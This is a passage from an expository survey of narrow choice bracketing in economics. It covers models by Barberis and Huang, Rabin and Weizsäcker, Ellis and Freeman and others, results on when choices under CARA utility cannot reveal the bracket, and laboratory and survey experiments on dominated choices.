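Both of the last two columns rise with the product α(λ − 1), and neither shows much sign of depending on α or λ separately. The third and fourth rows are nearly indistinguishable, although one has more than twice the α of the other. This isn't a coincidence. Rearranging the model's condition for stock prices shows that the equity premium is approximately

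(1 − α) × 0.12% + α(λ − 1) × S,

where S is the average amount by which stocks fall short of the risk-free rate, counting a year without a shortfall as zero. Market data of this kind therefore cannot separate α from λ any better than a refused coin toss can.

The payments also limit how large an equity premium the model can explain. Barberis and Huang consider it unreasonable for someone with $75,000 to pay more than $40 to avoid the $250 bet. Under that limit, their model can generate an equity premium above 3%, but not one of 5%. Narrow framing therefore does far better than loss aversion over total wealth, but it is hard to produce very large premiums with it without assuming implausible caution about small bets.

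Barberis and Huang acknowledge that some readers will find the explanation too simple, since it assumes that falling stock prices hurt investors directly and concludes that investors dislike stocks. Rival explanations for why households stay out of the market include transaction costs and other risks correlated with stocks. The survey cites one early test, a Dutch study by Dimmock in which people with greater loss aversion were less likely to own stocks. That supports the role of loss aversion (λ) in the model but doesn't show that anyone frames stocks narrowly.

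The model also does not specify what b₀ measures. It may reflect regret, since a losing investment results from a specific decision and the investor may reasonably want to avoid the pain of having made it. Another possibility, which Barberis and Huang take from Kahneman, is that people think intuitively and rely on the most accessible information, and the odds of a single bet are easier to picture than the odds of total wealth. b₀ is a stable preference if the cause is regret, but if the cause is accessibility, narrow framing is a mistake and b₀ should fall as people learn or when someone shows them the totals. People made fewer dominated choices when experimenters presented the combined gambles, which favours the accessibility explanation, at least for that kind of problem.

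### One utility function at both levels

Barberis and Huang use a smooth function for total wealth and a kinked one for the separate gambles. Rabin and Weizsäcker simplify this by applying the same utility function u at both levels. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the outcomes of the separate decisions, the person chooses the combination with the highest value of

U = (1 − α)E[u(x₁ + x₂ + …)] + α(E[u(x₁)] + E[u(x₂)] + …).

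Rabin and Weizsäcker call this the global-plus-local form because the joint term is global and the separate terms are local. They put the weight α on the joint term, so 1 − α measures narrowness. Ellis and Freeman put α on the separate term, as the formula above does. An α of 0.9 therefore means almost fully broad bracketing in Rabin and Weizsäcker's notation and almost fully narrow bracketing in Ellis and Freeman's.

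A person whose utility is linear apart from a loss-aversion coefficient of λ = 2.5 values one play of Samuelson's bet at −25 for any α, because there is no other play to combine it with. The same person values two plays at +25 under joint evaluation and −50 under separate evaluation.

| α | Value of taking both plays | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +25 | Take both |
| 0.5 | −12.5 | Refuse |
| 1 | −50 | Refuse |

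The person switches from taking both plays to refusing them at α = 1/3. More generally, someone who must either take both plays or refuse both will take them when λ is below (3 + α)/(1 + α), a limit that falls from 3 to 2 as α rises from 0 to 1.

Other combinations of α and λ also give the value of −12.5 in the middle row, including α = 1 with λ = 2.125 and α = 0 with λ = 3.25. At a given choice precision, the logit model therefore predicts the same refusal rate for all three people, although their bracketing ranges from fully broad to fully narrow. Their predicted refusal rates would differ for a single play, which is worth −62.5 to the broad bracketer and −6.25 to the narrow one.

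In the global-plus-local form, a single bet with no other money in the bracket has the same value at both levels, so α cancels out. In Barberis and Huang's model, however, α affects the choice even when there is only one bet. Their joint term includes the person's other wealth and has no kink, so a small bet has a different value in the joint term than in the separate term.

The form also shows how narrowly a person must evaluate choices to pick a dominated combination. In Tversky and Kahneman's original problem, with γ = 0.12, λ = 2.25 and no probability weighting, a person picks the dominated pair A and D when α is above about 0.6. Below that, they take both gambles. But Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that, unless u belongs to the CARA family, for every positive α there is some pair of independent choices in which the person picks a dominated combination.

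This is because two combinations can have almost identical totals. If one pays only a cent more than the other in every case, the joint term is nearly the same for both, and even a small weight on separate evaluation can lead someone to choose the worse one. The loss may be tiny, so the theorem doesn't show that slightly narrow bracketers make costly mistakes.

### Choosing each part given the others

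Ellis and Freeman adapt the same idea to a person who makes one decision at a time. In each part of the problem, the person takes the choices in the other parts as given and picks the x that maximises

αu(x) + (1 − α)u(x + the sum of the other choices).

Here u can be any increasing utility function over what the person receives, whereas Rabin and Weizsäcker's version requires a probability-weighted average of utilities.

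This change can produce more than one answer. In the two-play example with λ = 2.5 and α = 0, if the person expects to refuse the second play, taking the first is worth −25, so they refuse both. If they expect to accept the second play, adding the first raises the joint value from −25 to +25, so they accept both. Economists call each of these plans a personal equilibrium, meaning that no single choice could be improved while the others stay the same.

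For a general α, adding the first play to the second is worth 50(1 − α) − 25α, which is positive when α is below 2/3. Refusing both remains an equilibrium throughout this range, so a learner who uses only the equilibrium condition must allow for either answer.

Ellis and Freeman narrow the possibilities by assuming the person picks the equilibrium with the highest weighted total of the separate and joint values. In this example, that assumption brings the switching point back to 1/3. When both versions use expected utility, it always agrees with the global-plus-local form, because the combination with the highest total is always an equilibrium.

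### Bracketing without a weighted average

The weighted mix describes how much people evaluate decisions separately, but not why they do so or which decisions they evaluate together. Other theories offer explanations for both, and some of their predictions differ.

Zhang derives bracketing from a weaker version of the independence axiom, the assumption that gives expected utility its probability-weighted form. Besides the fully narrow case described earlier, the theory allows someone to bracket only one of two sources of risk. With outcomes x from source 1, the value is

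Σ P(x) w(x, CE(source 2 given x)),

where w is the utility of a pair of sure outcomes and CE is the certainty equivalent. The person first reduces the risk in source 2 to a sure amount, and then evaluates source 1 with that amount included.

This makes the effects one-sided. Suppose an investor brackets the risk in her pension but not in her trading account, and she takes more risk when she has more money. A sure increase in her pension will lead her to take more risk in the trading account, but a sure gain in the trading account won't change how she invests the pension. In the global-plus-local form with α below 1, extra money in either account can change the choices in the other.

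Zhang also distinguishes bracketing from correlation neglect, the mistake about correlated gambles described earlier. For example, suppose one bet wins $110 on heads and loses $100 on tails, and a second bet on the same coin toss does the reverse, so the pair guarantees $10. With λ = 2.5, the global-plus-local form predicts that a person who can take any combination will take both bets unless α is above 1/15. But someone who adds up the outcomes while wrongly treating the bets as independent sees a quarter chance of losing $200 and refuses both. A learner using the weighted mix would wrongly classify this person as a partly narrow bracketer.

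Zhang leaves the weighted mix out of the theory because bracketing is supposed to save effort, and calculating both the separate and the joint value takes more work than calculating either one. Zhang adds that the mix best describes only about 5% of Ellis and Freeman's participants. The effort argument is persuasive if bracketing is a shortcut, but weaker if people care about separate outcomes because of regret, since they would then have a reason to consider both values.

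Reference points play the central role in another theory. Vorjohann (2020), in *Reference-dependent choice bracketing*, assumes that a narrow bracketer thinks about one bracket at a time while imagining that everything else stays at a familiar level. With two brackets and reference levels r₁ and r₂, the person maximises

E[u(x₁, r₂)] + E[u(r₁, x₂)],

where u is the utility function that they would use if they bracketed broadly. The usual narrow formula for money is the case in which u depends on the total and both reference levels are zero.

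Changing the reference levels can reverse a choice. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, with the same utility function as before, the formula predicts that a person whose reference levels are both zero picks A and D. If the person is instead used to gaining $240 in the first decision and losing $750 in the second, they judge A and B as though they will lose $750 anyway, and narrowly prefer B. They judge C and D as though they have already gained $240, and narrowly prefer C. They therefore pick B and C, the pair that dominates A and D, even though they never consider both changes at once. The weighted mix has no parameter for such reference levels.

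For goods other than money, Vorjohann's model predicts that narrow bracketers treat substitutes as more complementary than they are, and complements as less complementary than they are. It therefore predicts that two people who trade from their existing possessions will trade too little when the goods are substitutes and too much when they are complements. The model also allows a person to put some decisions into one bracket and leave others out. Vorjohann criticises the global-plus-local form because a single weight cannot represent a change in which decisions are grouped together.

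Her own online experiment only partly supports her theory. It compared what people would pay for a portfolio of two assets when they saw information about both assets together and when they saw it only separately. The results fully supported her assumption that the two kinds of bracketing agree near the reference point, and partly supported the assumption about correlation neglect. They did not support the prediction about how the reference point changes people's choices, which most clearly distinguishes her theory from the others.

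In Chen Lian's theory of narrow thinking, as Zhang summarizes it, a person makes each decision with imperfect knowledge of the others, as if several selves with the same goal were playing a game without being able to share everything they know. Each self responds to what it expects the others to do. Ellis and Freeman observe that this leads to their form of narrow bracketing only if the person expects, on average, to buy nothing in the other decisions. Lian's theory therefore implies that people take their other choices into account only as far as they can predict them. Under the weighted mix, by contrast, a person with α above 0 undervalues the interaction between choices even when they know exactly what the other choices are.

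In Botond Kőszegi and Filip Matějka's model, paying attention to changes in prices and tastes takes effort. To limit this effort, a consumer may set mental budgets, considering trade-offs within a category such as entertainment but not between categories. They may also diversify naively, spreading their choices without working out the best mix. Because the brackets depend on what is worth attending to, they should widen when attention takes less effort, whereas the weighted mix with a fixed α would stay the same.

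These explanations based on limited attention have trouble with the simplest experiments. Vorjohann notes that people bracket narrowly even when prices and preferences are certain, and Tversky and Kahneman's participants were shown all the odds and payoffs. Modibo Camara's work, which Zhang also summarises, offers a reason that doesn't depend on missing information. When there are many decisions, finding the best combination can require an impractical amount of computation. Camara shows that an expected-utility maximiser can avoid this only if their utility is close to a sum of separate parts, in which case the practical method of choosing involves narrow bracketing. This could plausibly explain the behaviour of someone managing hundreds of purchases, but it is a less plausible explanation for choices about two coin tosses, where there are only four combinations to compare.

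## When choices cannot reveal the bracket

For some preferences, the best combination of choices is the best option from each decision. Narrow and broad bracketers who share such preferences behave identically, so their choices cannot distinguish them. Economists call a parameter identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value, and for these people the bracket is not identified. For most other people it is, but only if the data include decisions where narrow and broad bracketers would choose differently.

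### Constant absolute risk aversion

The standard example is CARA, with utility u(x) = −exp(−rx) and r above zero. Suppose that a person picks a gamble X in one decision and an independent gamble Y in another. The expected utility of the total is

E[u(X + Y)] = −E[exp(−rX) × exp(−rY)] = −E[exp(−rX)] × E[exp(−rY)].

The first equality holds because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. The second holds because the gambles are independent, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The factor for Y is always positive, so whatever the person does in the second decision, the best X is the one with the smallest E[exp(−rX)], which is also the X a narrow bracketer picks.

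Tversky and Kahneman's problem is a numerical example of this. The table uses r = 0.001. Each option's factor is in the margins, and each cell is the product of its row and column factors. Lower values are better, and the figures are rounded.

| | C (0% risk): 2.117 | D (gamble): 2.289 |
|---|---|---|
| A (sure $240): 0.787 | 1.665 | 1.800 |
| B (gamble): 0.842 | 1.782 | 1.927 |

A narrow bracketer compares the row factors and the column factors separately, while a broad bracketer compares the cells. The smallest cell is always where the smallest row factor meets the smallest column factor, so both choose A and C. The narrowness weight α does not affect these choices, because the same pair maximises both parts of the weighted mix.

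Outside wealth cancels out in the same way, because adding a sure sum w multiplies every cell by exp(−rw). *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) quotes Barseghyan and colleagues, who consider this an advantage of CARA for estimating risk preferences from insurance choices, because researchers often don't know a household's wealth.

Under this equivalence, narrow and broad bracketers have the same best choice, but they may make mistakes at different rates. In the logit formulas given earlier, the narrow likelihood adds the two factors and the broad likelihood multiplies them. With φ = 10, a narrow bracketer picks B and C 31% of the time and a broad bracketer 19%. This difference comes entirely from the assumption that errors depend on differences in utility, so a learner that treats it as evidence about the bracket is relying on that assumption. If errors depend on differences in dollars instead,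 the two likelihoods are identical, because under CARA the certainty equivalent of X + Y is the sum of the two certainty equivalents.

### Correlated gambles

When the risks are not independent, the average of the product is no longer the product of the averages, and the bracket matters again even under CARA. For example, a shopkeeper earns $1,000 in a sunny week and nothing in a rainy one, with equal chances. A contract would pay her $400 if it rains and cost her $450 if it doesn't. On its own, the contract loses $25 on average, so a risk-averse narrow bracketer rejects it. Combined with the shop's income, it leaves her with $550 in a sunny week and $400 in a rainy one. With r = 0.001, a broad bracketer values the week at $472 with the contract and $380 without it, so she accepts it. Zheng and Zhou (2025), in *Too risky to hedge*, describe this kind of mistake, in which narrow bracketers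 neglect opportunities to hedge because they overlook the risks they already face.

Rabin and Weizsäcker connect this to a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Any narrow bracketer who isn't risk neutral will choose a dominated combination in some series of choices between correlated gambles. For example, a narrow bracketer with r = 0.001 refuses both of the earlier opposite bets on one coin toss, although together they pay a sure $10. Only linear utility rules this out, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages however the gambles are related.

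Someone may refuse a hedge because of narrow bracketing or because of correlation neglect, which Zhang treats as a separate mistake. If someone with CARA preferences takes correlated risks to be independent, the factorisation applies to the problem as they see it, so they choose exactly as a narrow bracketer would. Hedging decisions can therefore show that someone with CARA preferences isn't combining risks correctly, but not which mistake they are making.

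### Additive money values

*Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices* (Fallucchi and Kaufmann, 2021) gives a general condition. A person picks X from one set and Y from another, and cares only about the total X + Y. The options can be gambles or bundles of goods, such as an amount of work and a payment.

Let M(X) be the most that the person would pay for X when everything is in view. Under some continuity assumptions, the two kinds of bracketing are indistinguishable exactly when

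M(X + Y) = M(X) + M(Y) for all X and Y.

If the condition holds, choosing the most valuable option from each set gives the most valuable total, so narrow and broad bracketers make the same choices. If it fails, two offers are enough to tell them apart. Suppose someone would pay $60 for a tent, $40 for a sleeping bag and $130 for both. If the tent costs $65 and the sleeping bag $45, a narrow bracketer buys neither, while a broad bracketer buys both for $110. If the pair were instead worth less than the sum of its parts, a narrow bracketer would buy too much at prices slightly below the separate values.

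What additivity requires depends on what people are choosing.

With several goods, utility must be linear for choices not to reveal the bracket if both decisions can involve the same goods. Someone whose money value is additive must dislike 30 tasks exactly twice as much as 15, because the 30 could be split evenly between the decisions. Ellis and Freeman independently reached the same result for linear utility. The condition is weaker if the decisions share only money. When one decision sets all of a person's work and the other sets all of their food, the value of work and the value of food can each be curved, as long as neither affects the other and utility is linear in money.

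If choices cannot reveal the bracket, adding a sure sum w must raise a gamble's value by exactly w, so the risk premium can't change with wealth. Among expected-utility preferences, only constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and its linear limit, risk neutrality, have this property.

Fallucchi and Kaufmann argue that additivity over risky options implies expected utility. They split a gamble into parts that pay in mutually exclusive events, such as one part that pays if it rains and another that pays if it doesn't. If the values of those parts add up, the person's preferences over what they get if it rains don't depend on what they would get if it doesn't, which is the independence axiom.

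The last argument needs care because CARA is additive only for independent gambles, and parts that can never pay together are not independent. With r = 0.001, $1,000 on heads is worth $380, and so is $1,000 on tails. Together they guarantee $1,000, which is more than the $760 sum of their separate values. Requiring money values to add up for every pair of gambles, including dependent ones, would leave only risk neutrality.

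Requiring additivity only for independent gambles doesn't imply expected utility. For example, a person might value each gamble at the average of two CARA certainty equivalents, one calculated with a low r and one with a high r. Each is additive over independent gambles, so their average is too, but no single utility function produces that average. *Monotone additive statistics* characterises all preferences under which separate choices between independent gambles never produce a dominated combination, and notes that this property is conceptually distinct from expected utility. A learner can therefore conclude that such preferences are CARA only if it has already assumed expected utility.

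### Prices that vary with context

In *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers*, the 2025 revision of their paper, Fallucchi and Kaufmann restate the condition in terms of prices. An observer can tell the brackets apart if and only if the person would pay more for some bundle in one choice than in another. A narrow bracketer will then buy the bundle where it is expensive and sell it where it is cheap, even when making both choices at once. They tested this by trying to profit from such trades with their participants.

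Square-root utility gives a simple case. A person with u(x) = √x faces two independent gambles:

| Gamble (even chances) | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 or $100 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| $300 or $400 | $350 | about $348.20 | about $1.80 |

The second gamble is the first plus $300. A narrow bracketer who is offered a sure $26 in place of the first and a sure $348 in place of the second takes the $26 and refuses the $348, which leaves an even chance of $326 or $426. The reverse choices would have given an even chance of $348 or $448, so the person ends up $22 worse off for certain. The $22 is the difference between the $48 they in effect paid to keep one $100 coin toss and the $26 they accepted for an equivalent one.

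A broad bracketer with the same utility keeps both gambles and values the combination at about $396.80. The narrow bracketer's combination is worth about $374.30.

Rabin and Weizsäcker show that this works for any change in the risk premium. Their Proposition 1 considers a gamble and a copy with a fixed sum added to every outcome. If the risk premiums of the two differ by more than some amount, there is a pair of independent two-option decisions in which a narrow bracketer gives up that amount for certain. In the proof, the person accepts a sure payment slightly above the certainty equivalent of the gamble with the larger premium, and refuses one slightly below the certainty equivalent of the other gamble. In the square-root example, the premium changes by about $23.20, so the $22 loss is close to the maximum for these two gambles. The proof assumes that the person can compare all gambles,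 prefers more money and has a certainty equivalent for each gamble. It doesn't assume expected utility, so it also covers people who weight probabilities.

Proposition 2 shows how large the loss can be when the person does maximise expected utility with a smooth function. It uses the largest horizontal gap, in dollars, between the person's utility function and the CARA curve that fits it best over some range of payoffs. Some pair of decisions within that range will cost a narrow bracketer an amount arbitrarily close to this gap. For most commonly used functions, the gap grows without limit as the range widens, although Rabin and Weizsäcker concede that narrow bracketing becomes less plausible for very large payoffs.

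Proposition 3 is the result mentioned earlier for partial-narrow bracketers. It requires only decisions between a sure payment and a 50-50 gamble, and it holds even if the joint part of the person's evaluation is CARA, as long as the separate part isn't. The converse of all three propositions also holds: someone with CARA preferences never picks a dominated combination of independent gambles.

These results guarantee that some decisions would reveal the bracket, but those decisions may be hard to find. If the person with square-root utility also counts $20,000 of savings in every evaluation, the premium for the $100 gamble is about three cents. Adding $300 changes it by around a twentieth of a cent, so no realistic experiment could detect whether that person combines the two decisions.

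### When not knowing the bracket is harmless

If a person really has CARA preferences, a learner loses very little by not knowing whether that person evaluated choices separately or together. Either assumption correctly identifies the best choice from any new set of independent gambles, whatever the stakes. The two assumptions lead to different predictions only for correlated risks, such as the shopkeeper's contract.

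The more common danger is that a learner assumes CARA because it is convenient, which removes the bracket from the model even though it still affects how the person behaves. Suppose the learner sees the square-root person value the first gamble at $25. A CARA function with r of about 0.024 fits this perfectly and implies the same $25 premium for the second gamble, which makes it worth $325. The learner therefore predicts that the person would exchange the second gamble for a sure $330, when the person actually wants more than $348.

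Rabin and Weizsäcker report wide agreement among economists that CARA isn't the best-fitting class of preferences. They warn that such evidence depends on the assumed bracket, but this seems to apply more to estimates of how people depart from CARA than to the rejection of CARA. Someone with CARA preferences makes the same choices under either bracket, so choices that rule out CARA under one bracket also rule it out under the other, provided that the risks are independent and errors can't explain the pattern. The students in the experiment by Harrison and colleagues took more risks when the sure amount was larger, which is therefore hard to reconcile with CARA however they bracketed.

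### Decisions observed one at a time

A data set may contain only one decision per person, or only decisions whose outcomes are never added together. Such data lack the variation needed to reveal a person's bracket, though the bracket may matter a great deal in other situations.

Suppose a worker must do 15 tasks and requires at least $2 to do 15 more. The worker's dislike of n tasks, measured in dollars, is kn², so each task is worse than the one before. If the worker brackets narrowly, they evaluate the extra tasks as if they were the first 15, and 225k = 2. If the worker brackets broadly, the extra tasks are tasks 16 to 30, and (900 − 225)k = 2. Both versions fit the observed wage. But if an employer offers the same worker a single block of 30 tasks and no other work is required, the narrow version predicts a minimum payment of $8, and the broad version predicts about $2.67.

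The ambiguity matters when the amount of required work changes or the employer groups the tasks differently in the offer, but not when the employer only wants to know what to pay for another 15 tasks on the same terms. Fallucchi and Kaufmann raise this problem about a study by Dube and colleagues, which measured how strongly workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, respond to pay. The measured response doesn't depend on the bracket, but attributing it entirely to preferences may give wrong predictions about new labour policies. With only one observation per worker, the data can't separate the effects of preferences and brackets. Fallucchi and Kaufmann suggest collecting several observations per worker, or making and testing further assumptions about how preferences and brackets vary across the population.

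### Bracket, loss aversion and noise

Even when decisions do combine, the data may still not reveal the bracket if several parameters have similar effects on choices. The earlier examples showed that either α or the loss-aversion coefficient λ can explain the same choices, and choice precision φ can be a third explanation. Research on reward learning has found the same kind of ambiguity between what an agent wants and how it chooses.

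The people in the next table can take two plays of Samuelson's $200/$100 bet or refuse both. Their preferences follow the global-plus-local form, with no outside money in the bracket. The last column covers the case where someone shows them the combined outcomes and they then evaluate the total.

| α | λ | φ | Refuse both plays | Refuse a single play | Refuse both when shown totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
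| 1 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 62% | 56% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 62% | 73% | 27% |
| 0 | 3.25 | 0.04 | 62% | 92% | 62% |

A learner who sees only the 62% can predict how often these people will refuse the same offer again, but very little else. Showing these people the totals would change the first two's choices a lot and wouldn't affect the third's.

More data can separate the parameters in this model. The log-odds of refusing a single play that wins G or loses L are φ(λL − G)/2. Raising the prize from $200 to $300 lowers them by 50φ, so the refusal rates at those two prizes give φ, and either rate then gives λ. For example, the person in the middle row refuses the $200 prize 73% of the time and the $300 prize 27% of the time, so φ = 0.04 and λ = 2.5. With φ and λ known, the refusal rate for two plays gives α. This only works if φ is the same for one play and two plays. If people make more errors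 when a problem has more parts, the extra errors could look like a different bracket. The method also depends on the model, since in Barberis and Huang's version more single coin tosses don't separate α from λ.

Ellis and Freeman note that a familiar design like Tversky and Kahneman's can rule out broad bracketing but never narrow bracketing. A narrow bracketer could choose any of the four pairs, depending on their risk preferences. For instance, a risk-averse one might pick A and C, and a risk-seeking one B and D. A broad bracketer could also choose either of those pairs, so avoiding the dominated combination doesn't show whether someone brackets narrowly or broadly.

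Comparisons between groups can mislead for the same reason. In the work example, a partly narrow bracketer with 15 required tasks will do another 15 for a minimum of 675k − 450αk dollars. If listing the total number of tasks in the offer makes the worker count them all, the minimum rises to 675k. The gap of 450αk can therefore be large either because the worker brackets narrowly or because extra work quickly becomes more unpleasant. Fallucchi and Kaufmann found that this gap was larger among women than among men, which on its own would suggest that women bracket more narrowly. When they estimated both parameters together, they found a gender difference in how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant, but none in bracketing.

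## Experiments that test how people bracket

An experimenter can offer decisions where narrow and broad bracketers with the same preferences would act differently. The simplest method is to offer a dominated combination and count how many people choose it.

### Dominated pairs in the laboratory

Rabin and Weizsäcker gave each of 190 people, mostly students, at University College London one of four versions of Tversky and Kahneman's problem. They used pounds and divided the amounts by 100, so that A was a sure £2.40 and D was a 75% chance of losing £10. A day before each session, they emailed the participants to promise £22 for turning up, and in the paid versions any losses came out of that sum. They hoped people would already think of the £22 as their own, so that losing part of it would feel like a real loss.

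| Version | People | A and C | A and D (dominated) | B and C | B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small stakes, paid | 53 | 21% | 28% | 11% | 40% |
| Small stakes, hypothetical | 44 | 16% | 34% | 9% | 41% |
| Large stakes, hypothetical | 48 | 15% | 54% | 8% | 23% |
| Small stakes, paid, totals shown | 45 | 11% | 0% | 38% | 51% |

In the last version, people chose one gamble from a list of the four combined gambles. The dominated pair appeared as a single gamble with a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60, and nobody chose it. In the first version, 28% chose it with the same payoffs and odds, so the difference must come from how the experimenters presented the problem.

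Real payment made little difference, since the gap between 28% and 34% could easily be due to chance. Multiplying the hypothetical stakes by 100 raised the share choosing the dominated pair, A and D, to 54%. Greater caution about large gains is enough to explain this rise, even if people did not bracket more narrowly. The share choosing A rose from 50% to 69%, while the share choosing D barely moved, from 75% to 77%. If people had picked their two options independently at those rates, about 38% and 53% would have chosen the dominated pair, close to the actual shares.

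### The survey, and a puzzle in it

In the survey, Rabin and Weizsäcker asked similar questions of 1,130 members of a panel representing US households. All the payoffs were hypothetical. They used the original problem (Example 1), the one with only positive totals described earlier (Example 3), and two new ones. In three of the four examples, they showed some randomly chosen people the totals instead of the separate decisions.

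| Example | Dominated pair, separate decisions | Dominated pair, totals shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 4 | 40% | 3% |

Example 2 had a different result from the others. The first decision was between no gain or loss and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600. The second was between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Turning down the first gamble and taking the second gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Taking the first gamble and the sure loss dominates that pair, because it gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. When both pairs were on the same list, 29% of people still chose the dominated one. Narrow bracketing can't be the reason, because there was only one decision to make. Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that they have no good explanation. They suggest that some people may have liked the option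 with fewer non-zero amounts, or that the $1,000 loss looked worse next to a gain of only $100.

Broad presentation is only part of the reason for the low figure in Example 4. Most people who saw the totals took a sure $200, which left few to choose between the dominated pair and the better one. Among people who chose one of those two, roughly a fifth picked the dominated one in Examples 1 and 4, compared with about half of one group and three quarters of another in Example 2. People evidently make some dominated choices for reasons unrelated to bracketing, so a learner who treats every such choice as a sign of narrow bracketing will overestimate how common it is.

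Even so, the survey is strong evidence against the idea that everyone brackets broadly. Two groups faced the same 16 combinations of choices from Examples 2 and 4. One group saw Example 2 as separate decisions and Example 4 as totals, and the other group saw the reverse. In both groups, at least 55% chose a dominated pair in one example or the other. No mixture of broad bracketers who all prefer more money to less could produce this result.

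Showing the two decisions together did not consistently change how often people chose the dominated pair. In Example 2, 53% chose it when both decisions were on one screen and 44% when four other tasks came between them. In Example 4, 36% chose it when both decisions were on one screen and 43% when they were on separate screens. People seem able to treat two decisions separately even when they see them together.

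### Tests that a narrow bracketer can fail

For the reasons given in the previous section, this kind of experiment can never provide evidence against narrow bracketing. In the paid London version, 72% of people avoided the dominated pair, and their choices don't show how they were bracketing. To work this out, Rabin and Weizsäcker use a structural model that assumes everyone has the same risk preferences, and they estimate that about 11% of people bracket broadly.

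Ellis and Freeman designed an experiment that can reject either narrow or broad bracketing without assuming a utility function. Each decision has one or two parts, whose payoffs are added together. If the same part appears in two decisions, a narrow bracketer must make the same choice in it both times, regardless of what else the decisions include. If two decisions offer the same total payoffs, divided differently into parts, a broad bracketer must choose the same total in both. A broad bracketer must also never choose a combination when another pays at least as much in every case and more in some.

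In the risk experiment, 99 people from student subject pools in Canada divided tokens between two assets. One asset paid if a die showed 1 to 3, and the other paid if it showed 4 to 6. The same roll determined the payoffs for both parts of a decision. Ellis and Freeman paid each person for one randomly chosen decision, so no one earned money from more than one decision.

| Decision | Part | Tokens | Pay per token on 1–3 | Pay per token on 4–6 |
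|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 10 | $1 | $1.20 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | Only | 14 | $2 | $2 |
| 3 | First | 10 | $1 | $1 |
| 3 | Second | 10 | $1 | $1.20 |
| 4 | Only | 16 | $1 | $1 |
| 5 | Only | 10 | $1 | $1.20 |

Decision 1 shows how the tests work. The most common answer was to put four tokens on low numbers and six on high numbers in the first part, and to split the second part evenly. Together, these choices pay $12 on a low roll and $15.20 on a high one. Each choice looks sensible alone, because the first puts more tokens on the better-paying asset and the second removes all risk.

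Someone who adds up the parts can do better than the common answer. Only the first part offers the extra 20 cents for high numbers, so all ten of its tokens should go there, which pays $12 on a high roll. Putting 14 of the second part's 16 tokens on low numbers and two on high then makes the total $14 whatever the die shows. Someone who doesn't mind risk can keep the first ten tokens on high numbers but put only 12 of the second part's tokens on low numbers and four on high. This pays $16 on a high roll and $12 on a low one, which is 80 cents more than the common answer on a high roll and the same on a low one.

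In Decision 2, people could get the same sure $14 in a single part by splitting the 14 tokens evenly, and 66% did. If they bracketed broadly, they would also have reached $14 on either roll in Decision 1, but only one person in the experiment came close.

For the narrow test, the first part of Decision 1, the second part of Decision 3 and the whole of Decision 5 are the same. The second part of Decision 1 is the same as Decision 4. The next table shows how many of the 99 people passed each test. An error means that moving one token in one part would be enough for the person to pass. The last column comes from Ellis and Freeman's online appendix.

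| Test | Passed exactly | Passed with one error | Chance that random choices pass with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: same choice in every repeated part | 29 | 44 | 0.4% |
| Broad: same total in Decisions 1 and 2 | 13 | 20 | 52% |
| Broad: no money left on the table in Decisions 1 and 3 | 7 | 8 | 7% |

The narrow test is much harder to pass by luck, yet far more people passed it. Participants did no better than random choice at avoiding waste, although they were clearly not choosing at random. They consistently balanced each part, which kept them away from the lopsided choices that a broad bracketer has to make.

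One reason for the 52% is that anyone who puts more than eight tokens on low numbers in Decision 2 passes automatically, because Decision 1 can't produce that total. Random choices often do this, but real people seldom did. The automatic pass also makes the test useless when two errors are allowed, because moving two tokens away from an even split in Decision 2 is then enough to pass. With two errors allowed, 87 of the 99 people pass.

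Ellis and Freeman also ran a stricter test on all five decisions together. A person passes if a single ranking of outcomes could explain every choice and that ranking treats low and high rolls alike, as it should when they are equally likely. With two errors allowed, 43 of the 99 people pass as narrow bracketers and nobody passes as a broad bracketer. Random choices would almost never pass, so this is strong evidence that narrow bracketing describes many people accurately. The other 56 people fit neither model by this standard.

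### Sorting people into types

Ellis and Freeman repeated the design in two other settings with different people. In the social experiment, participants divided money between two strangers. In the shopping experiment, they bought imaginary apples and oranges at one or two stores, and the experimenters paid them according to a formula:

pay = (2/5) × (√apples + √oranges)².

With the formula fixed, preferences are no longer unknown, because anyone who wants more money should maximise the payment it gives. In the first decision, apples cost twice as much as oranges at the first store and the same as oranges at the second. Someone who treats each store as the only one buys one apple and six oranges at the first and six of each at the second, for a total of seven apples and 12 oranges, worth $14.93. The best plan is to buy only oranges at the first store and mostly apples at the second, which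 gives ten of each and pays $16.

The published article reports that 40–43% of people in the three experiments were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing. These shares depend on how many errors the analyst allows, particularly in the shopping experiment. In that experiment, 15 of 101 people fitted narrow bracketing exactly and 11 fitted broad bracketing exactly. Allowing two errors raised these numbers to 40 and 15. Most of the change came from people who bought two apples and four oranges at the first store. That purchase is the second best for a narrow bracketer, and would pay only ten cents less than the best if that store were the only one. It is further from the broad solution, which has no apples. It is therefore reasonable to count these people as narrow bracketers who made a small mistake, but the 40% share depends on counting them this way.

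Ellis and Freeman classified everyone, including those who failed the tests, by the model that described them best. Flexible models fit more patterns of choice, so they adjusted for flexibility. For each person, they counted the errors under each model, worked out how many sets of answers the model would allow with that many errors, and chose the model that allowed the fewest. The risk experiment has about 63 million possible sets of answers. Narrow bracketing allows six of them with no errors and 606 with up to two, while broad bracketing allows 12 and 585. Partial-narrow bracketing allows 35,797 with no errors.

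| Experiment | People | Narrow | Broad | Partial-narrow | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 99 | 78% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| Social | 102 | 75% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Shopping | 101 | 67% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| All | 302 | 74% | 13% | 6% | 8% |

The 74% is much higher than the 40–43% because it includes people whose choices were closer to narrow bracketing than to anything else, even if they made several errors.

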